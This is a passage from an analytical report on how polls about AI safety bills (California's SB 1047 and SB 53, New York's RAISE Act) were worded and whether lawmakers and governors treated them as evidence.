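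AI was probably not a higher priority in 2024, because opinion of it has worsened since then. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to hurt society more than help it rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026.

Some of the 9% who told DHM that the economy or jobs were the biggest problem may have had AI in mind. In an Emerson College poll of 1,000 likely California voters in February 2026, reported by The Dallas Express, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry and 7.9% expected it to create more. But neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act dealt with automation, so someone worried about it had no particular reason to care about either bill.

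Worry about AI looks much greater when a pollster supplies a list of dangers. Carnegie asked which risks concerned people most and let them choose several. Privacy came first at 72%, followed by spam and fraud at 65%, misinformation at 64% and cybersecurity at 61%. Loss of human control of AI was chosen by 56%, but only 38% chose chemical, biological or radiological weapons, one of the main dangers the frontier AI bills were meant to prevent. Klaus and colleagues could not tell whether this was a considered judgement or people simply knew less about that risk.

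The polls by AIPI and the sponsors all mentioned biological weapons, a danger that most Californians did not count among their main worries. Mentioning it was fair because it was central to the bill, but doing so may have made the bill's purpose seem more urgent.

### From worry to a statute

People who worry about AI may still oppose a frontier AI bill or have no view on it. Their worry may be about privacy, which these bills left to other laws. They may want a rule but distrust the officials who would enforce it, or accept the rule only under certain conditions. Carnegie offered a conditional answer when it asked about protecting workers from displacement by AI. In that survey, 69% were in favour and 11% said it depended on the type of protection. The main polls on SB 1047 had no such option, so respondents who would accept the bill only under certain conditions had to choose a side or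 say they were neutral or unsure.

Siena Research Institute (2026) interviewed 810 New York residents by phone and online from 3 to 14 March 2026, about three months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It asked them to consider AI "in all aspects of life" and say whether "the advantages outweigh the disadvantages of AI, or are the disadvantages too great". The disadvantages were too great for 43%, while 37% said the advantages outweighed them and 19% did not know or declined to answer. The poll's margin of error was 3.6 points, but the margin on the gap between the two answers was about 6.4 points, so New Yorkers may have been evenly split.

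Worry about AI may not lead directly to support for regulation. Siena found that independents and members of small parties were the most negative about AI, with 49% saying its disadvantages were too great and 29% disagreeing. Republicans leaned the other way, by 46% to 31%. Yet Shelter reported that in Beacon's poll 82% of Republicans supported the RAISE Act, compared with 71% of unaffiliated voters, the opposite of what a direct link would predict. This is only a hint, because the surveys were ten months apart and Beacon's subgroup figures have other problems. One explanation may be that people who dislike AI also dislike or distrust government.

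Siena's question probably measured feelings about chatbots as much as views on regulation. Just before it, Siena asked people how familiar they were with ChatGPT and similar products. Among those who had never used a chatbot, 63% said the disadvantages were too great, compared with 26% of those who used one at least weekly.

### Neutral pollsters also choose words

A respondent could agree with both answers in Siena's question, believing that AI's advantages outweigh its disadvantages and also that the disadvantages are too great to leave unregulated. NBC News asked for a more direct comparison in a national poll that ended the day Siena's began. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% of registered voters thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite. The negative answer led by 23 points in NBC's poll and by 6 in Siena's. New York may differ from the rest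 of the country, but the wording and Siena's larger share without an opinion probably account for some of the gap.

Two polls also gave different impressions of trust in tech companies. Another Berkeley poll in 2025, by the university's Institute of Governmental Studies, asked whether voters trusted "tech companies and their leaders" to act in the best interests of California residents. California Insider's *Most California Voters Say Special Interests Have Too Much Influence on Policy* reported that 4% trusted them a lot and 58% not at all, so at most 42% had any trust. In the Politico survey, trust was above 42% among both Democrats and Republicans. The two questions probably measured different things, since a company can seem competent to make decisions about a technology without seeming to care about the public.

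The answer options in a poll can affect its results as much as the wording of the question. In Emerson's February poll, 47% of Californians opposed data centres in or near their communities and 24% supported them. In July, the Public Policy Institute of California, or PPIC (2026), found that 73% of adults opposed a data centre in their area that would support AI. Opinion may have hardened between the polls, but 29% of Emerson's respondents took neither side, and 66% of those who took a side were opposed.

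Survey questions about regulation are better when they let people say there is already too much. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a national survey in which 65% said government had done too little to regulate AI. The questionnaire also offered "too much", "about the right amount" and "not sure" (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans chose "too little". This is stronger evidence that people lean towards regulation than agreement with a single statement would be, though it does not show which regulation they wanted.

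### The rival polls that fit best

The neutral surveys agree most closely with AIPI's polls and the joint poll on the direction of opinion. Carnegie's respondents favoured required safety tests and put safety ahead of innovation. The University of Southern California's result on SB 1047 was also close to AIPI's in July. Nothing in these surveys suggests that Californians were inclined to oppose the bill by 46% to 28%, as the Chamber's poll implied.

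These surveys also cast doubt on the Chamber's finding that more voters felt positive about AI than negative. Jefferson Public Radio's *Just over half of Californians have negative views of AI* (2024) reported a very different result from PPIC four months later. The Chamber's pollster had found only 26% negative, but 37% of its respondents had chosen a neutral answer, so the options offered may explain some of the difference.

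The neutral surveys do not establish how large a majority supported SB 1047. Apart from the University of Southern California, the pollsters did not ask about the bill, and most of the surveys took place a year or more after the veto. The pollsters also did not ask people to weigh safety tests against the risk of lawsuits or the effect on open-source developers. In New York, the surveys reveal even less about support for the RAISE Act, because Siena did not ask about regulation. New Yorkers could be split over whether AI does more good than harm and still support the act by a wide margin, since people who like a product often want it tested.

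## Whether lawmakers and governors treated the polls as evidence

Officials can use a poll in at least three ways. They can treat it as a reason for a decision, so that a different result would have changed what they did. They can cite it to support a position they already hold. Or they can read it as a warning about the next election, whatever they think of the bill. A line in a press release could fit any of these, so officials' actions are often better evidence of how they used a poll than their statements. An official who took a position before any poll existed and then cited only the favourable results was probably using polls in the second way.

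### Votes before and after the polls

The state Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024. David Binder Research did not finish interviewing for the first major poll on the bill until the next day, so no senator could have based a vote on its 77% result. The table lists each later decision with the polls that were finished by then.

| Decision | Date in 2024 | Result | Support in polls finished by then |
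|---|---|---|---|
| First Senate vote | 21 May | 32–1 | No polls |
| Wiener's amendments | 15 August | Bill narrowed | 77%, 59%, 65%, 28% |
| Assembly vote | 28 August | 48–16 | The same four, and 70% |
| Final Senate vote | 29 August | 30–9 | The same five |
| Newsom's decision | 29 September | Veto | The same five, 78% (national) and 62% (joint poll) |

Not all of these results were public when the decision came. The Future of Life Institute publicised AIPI's 59% on 23 July, but the Chamber of Commerce held back its 28% until just before the Assembly vote. Senator Scott Wiener's office also gave slightly different counts for the August votes, 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Legislators can add or change votes after a roll call, which probably explains the difference.

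Senate votes against SB 1047 rose from 1 in May, before the polls, to 9 in August, after them, although Wiener had narrowed the bill and four of the five polls had found majority support. Senators had not necessarily changed their minds. Votes in favour fell by only two, while the number of seats recording no vote fell from seven to one. A bill needs 21 of the Senate's 40 votes to pass, however many senators oppose it, so for a senator who disliked the bill in May, not voting had much the same effect as voting no. By August, the campaign against the bill may have pushed some of these senators to take a side.

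The timing therefore rules out polls as a cause of the first vote, but not of the later ones. Favourable polls may have kept some supporters from yielding to industry pressure, and the Chamber's poll may have lost the bill a few votes in the Assembly, where it passed with seven more votes than it needed.

The joint poll could not have helped the bill pass the legislature, because AIPI did not start interviewing for it until two weeks after the final vote. But Astral Codex Ten described the poll's 62% result and then wrote that "based on considerations like these" the bill got through the legislature relatively smoothly.

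### What committee staff told legislators

In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill before its hearing, in which they describe the bill, quote letters from both sides, and list the organisations that have registered support or opposition. If legislators had treated polls as part of the case for a bill, the polls would probably appear in these analyses.

The earliest document, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), dates from 2 April, before any of the polls, so it cannot show whether staff would have used one, but it does show what kind of evidence they found persuasive. When the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, dismissed the dangers as imaginary, staff replied with public warnings from industry leaders and academics, and quoted endorsements of the bill from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also noted that leading AI companies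 had promised the White House similar safeguards.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the hearing on 18 June, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. Staff called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from the industry, but their discussion of the bill cited no poll to support this judgement about what the public deserved. The results of the May poll may not have been public yet. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had paid for that poll, but the excerpt that staff printed from its letter was about safety, national security and fair access for academics and start-ups.

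The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), also mentions no polling. Staff wrote it for a hearing on 11 September, shortly before the bill reached Newsom. They relied instead on the academics' report that Newsom had requested after the veto. They also listed changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The bill no longer required independent audits, its maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and its whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors.

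The change on contractors went against the only polling on the point, AIPI's early-August 2024 poll, in which 69% wanted to keep contractors covered. The question concerned SB 1047, so a legislator had good reason not to treat the result as an instruction. Still, the committee explained the changes by citing opponents' objections, and no pollster had shown that voters shared them.

Expert advice lost out in the same way. In an earlier analysis, *SB 53* (July 2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the academics' report to argue for third-party audits. Wiener agreed to add them, but they were gone from the bill by September. Organised opponents could override both the experts and the polls, so legislators evidently did not just follow the former and ignore the latter.

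The lists at the end of each analysis are the legislature's rough measure of support, and they have flaws too. In September 2025, 56 entries supported SB 53, five organisations opposed it and four more opposed it unless amended. Encode appeared three times among the 56, as Encode, Encode AI Corporation and Encode Justice. The lists show who was organised enough to write in, and they count a small start-up the same as a labour federation.

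The June 2024 list also shows that two organisations connected with the polling had taken sides on SB 1047. The Latino Community Foundation, whose survey later produced the 75% figure for Latino voters, had registered as a supporter, so its result belongs with the polls from sympathetic groups. The Insights Association, the market researchers' trade body, had registered as an opponent. Its guidance on "push" questions is general, but it was not neutral in this dispute.

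### "Polling at astronomical rates"

In early August 2024, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan gave public opinion as a reason to regulate AI, but she was not talking about SB 1047. "This is polling at astronomical rates," she said. People wanted protection from the risks of AI, she added, "and so we're going to do it". Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that had heard SB 1047 in June, but KQED's *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session* quotes her in a discussion of her own four AI bills. The article names two of them. AB 1836 restricted the use of digital replicas of dead people in films and recordings, and AB 2930 dealt with discrimination by automated decision tools. KQED contrasted the AI bills then before a Senate committee with SB 1047, which had provoked much more opposition from industry.

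Bauer-Kahan had already written her bills when she said "And so we're going to do it," though the remark sounds like a reason, and she did not name a poll in the quoted remarks. KQED followed her comment with a Pew Research Center finding that 67% of Americans familiar with chatbots such as ChatGPT worried more that government regulation would not go far enough than that it would go too far. That suggests a general appetite for regulation, but it is little evidence of opinion on digital replicas or decision tools. Newsom signed AB 1836 that September, but AB 2930 never reached him despite its supposed popularity.

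Wiener used polls more directly. In late August he cited the favourable ones and dismissed the Chamber's as a push poll. But he had introduced SB 1047 three months before the first poll, so polling could only have confirmed his position.

Wiener's amendments on 15 August are a better test of how he treated the polls. They included many of the changes that voters had just rejected, according to AIPI. He had a good reason to make them, since they made the bill easier to pass. Wiener cited polls to show that the public wanted the bill, but he did not use them to decide what was in it.

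Wiener had used polling this way before. *New Statewide Poll Shows Two-Thirds Support for SB 50*, from his Senate office, promoted a poll showing 66% support for his bill to allow apartment buildings near transit and job centres, soon after another poll had found 61%. The Senate never passed SB 50. California legislators had therefore seen a Wiener bill fail despite polling above 60%, and knew that such support did not guarantee passage.

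While SB 53 was awaiting Newsom's decision in September 2025, Wiener took a different approach in his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, which quoted eight supporters, mostly researchers and company founders, and did not mention a poll. He may have chosen arguments to suit a governor who had demanded scientific evidence a year earlier. One of the eight was the head of Omidyar Network, which funded Carnegie's survey, so the survey's funder had publicly backed SB 53 a few weeks before the results came out.

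### Newsom's veto and signature

Newsom mentioned no poll in his message vetoing SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, possibly on its own, but wrote that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

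Even a perfectly worded poll showing 80% support could not have met that demand, because Newsom was asking for evidence about what AI systems could do and which of them were dangerous. A poll can measure whether voters want dangerous models tested, but not whether a threshold of 10²⁶ operations correctly identifies those models.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it did not regulate small models, may not have been his real one. Astral Codex Ten doubted that "a single person in the world" believed the bill should fail for that reason, but a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument almost six months before the veto. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the coalition said the bill equated size with risk and did not address "small but malicious models". The Chamber and its allies repeated the argument in 2025, when they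 criticised SB 53 for exempting smaller companies.

The Chamber told poll respondents about heavy fines for small start-ups, but told legislators in its letters that the bill did too little about small models. These claims do not strictly contradict each other, because the coalition also worried about start-ups, and a bill can be too narrow in one respect and too burdensome in another. But if the Chamber influenced the reasoning in Newsom's veto message, it more likely did so through its letters than through its poll.

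Supporters of the bill also tried to show Newsom that a veto would hurt him politically. Economic Security Project Action released its national poll eleven days before the veto, and AIPI had warned that Californians would blame him for an AI disaster. These were weak threats. State law barred Newsom from a third term, so California voters could not vote him out at the next election. A national poll made more sense as pressure because he was widely seen as a possible presidential candidate, but this one measured only whether people wanted him to sign the bill, not whether a veto would change how they voted.

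Astral Codex Ten attributed the veto to donors, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The blog was repeating the suspicions of people who had just lost, and offered no direct evidence that Conway changed Newsom's mind. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in "oversight of massive corporations".

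A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. In the announcement, his office credited the academics' report, praised the bill's balance between safety and innovation, and pointed to the lack of federal action. The announcement did not mention a poll. It referred to public opinion only in Newsom's statement that the law would build "public trust" in AI.

Newsom's two decisions together are stronger evidence than either message. If majority support had been enough, he would have signed the first bill too. No known change in opinion explains why he signed the second, and Carnegie published its survey only after he had done so. But the second bill was much narrower than the first, followed recommendations Newsom had requested, and had Anthropic's support.

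Public opinion may still have affected whether Newsom acted at all. On the day of the veto, he promised to keep working on AI safety and turned to the academics for advice. If he had thought voters were indifferent, he could have let the matter drop. But he could also have had other reasons to continue, including his stated agreement with Wiener about the risk.

### Hochul's rewrite

In New York, Hochul faced re-election in 2026, so a poll suggesting that voters would reward her for signing the RAISE Act should have mattered more to her than similar polls did to Newsom. Beacon's 84% result was announced in a sponsored article before the legislature voted, and it had been public for six months when she decided. She neither vetoed the bill nor signed it as passed.

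David Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that Hochul's proposed rewrite used California's 15-day deadline for reporting most safety incidents and capped all fines at $1 million. The sponsors negotiated for about ten days and won back their 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations, as the New York State Senate announced.

Hochul's spokesperson told Dayen that New York was leading with "common-sense laws to protect children, families, and consumers" and that the governor was committed to "advancing AI responsibly." The statement did not mention a poll or explain the edits. Julie Samuels, a representative of the trade group Tech:NYC, argued in a Fox News article that matching California's law would help create a national standard, a reason Hochul could have given for the edits.

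The bill's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, did not rely on polling either when they announced the signing. They cited an international report on AI safety, another report warning that the chance to make effective rules might not last, and the millions that opponents had spent on lobbying. They left out Beacon's 84% figure, although supporters had used it for months in petitions to Hochul. It would have been awkward to cite in support of the final law, since Beacon had asked about the earlier version.

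Bores thought Hochul was under a different kind of electoral pressure. He was running for Congress, and the industry's political committees had begun attacking him. He told Rolling Stone, in remarks that Fox News quoted, that he had thought, "Oh, this is a message to the governor." He believed the industry wanted Hochul to fear she would be next. Bores had an obvious interest in presenting himself as the victim of a wider campaign, and he could not know what Hochul feared, but the committees attacking him were part of a group that had promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 elections.

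Dayen reported that Conway and Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for Hochul and that supporters of the bill had held one too. These fundraisers do not prove that donors bought a decision, especially since both sides held them. But a donor's support or an opponent's advertising is more definite than a poll respondent's statement that a bill might affect their vote. Even in 2026, almost no Californians named AI as the state's most important problem. An official could reasonably conclude that the issue would sway few voters in a governor's race but might sway a few wealthy donors.

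The wording of Beacon's poll also made Hochul's compromise easier. Because Shelter's description left out the ban on dangerous models and the fines, the poll gave her a reason to sign the RAISE Act but little reason to keep those provisions. She could drop the ban, cut the fines and still sign a law with the same name and much the same stated purpose. A question about the ban itself would have made the ban harder to drop.

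### How legislators respond to opinion data

Politicians sometimes change their votes when they learn what their constituents think. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, including a tax rebate, before a special legislative session in 2008. They then sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. The random selection makes it very unlikely that anything else caused the difference.

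The polls on SB 1047 lacked most of the features that made that experiment work. Butler and Nickerson were academics with no stake in the rebate, and each legislator received a single set of results. In California, most polls came from interested groups, and legislators who disliked the majority result could cite the Chamber's poll instead. The polls also gave no results by district. A poll of 1,000 Californians includes an average of 12 or 13 people from each of the 80 Assembly districts. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 28 points, so an Assembly member could learn almost nothing about local opinion from such a poll.

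Legislators may need such information because their own impressions are often wrong. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked how much support policies on nine issues in all had in the politicians' districts, and compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off. Broockman and Skovron suggested that this was partly because Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators.

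AI safety was not one of the nine issues, and it divided the parties less neatly than many others do, but the suggested cause could easily apply to it. A legislator who judged opinion on SB 1047 by letters and meetings would have heard disproportionately from technology companies, trade associations and organised advocates. In New York, Dayen found that an industry group was texting residents, urging them to oppose the RAISE Act. A fair survey could have corrected the impression such campaigns left, which is the best argument for commissioning polls on obscure bills and for writing their questions carefully.

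Making good data available may not be enough, however. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 legislators to look at estimates of opinion among their own constituents. Only 11% did so, despite repeated reminders, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. The New Mexico experiment involved a particular proposal shortly before a vote, which may be why it had more effect. If so, the polls on SB 1047 were well timed, but their credibility was a problem.

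The officials in California and New York behaved more like those in Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro's *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000). Jacobs and Shapiro studied Bill Clinton's failed attempt to reform health care in 1993 and 1994, drawing on interviews with officials, internal White House documents and news coverage. They concluded that Clinton and his advisers chose the policy largely to suit their own goals and used polls to find appealing ways to present it, which the book calls "crafted talk". They also cited Alan Monroe's finding that government policy matched majority opinion in 63% of cases between 1960 and 1979, but in only 55% between 1980 and 1993.

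Wiener's use of polls fits this account fairly well, since he wrote the bill first and cited favourable results afterwards. Campaigns can use message tests like the one in the May poll to choose their words. Wiener called SB 1047 a "commonsense" measure, Newsom's office applied the same word to SB 53, and Hochul's spokesperson used it about New York's laws. There is no evidence that any of them took the word from a poll. But calling a bill "commonsense" implies that most people already agree with it, and an official can do so without citing a survey.
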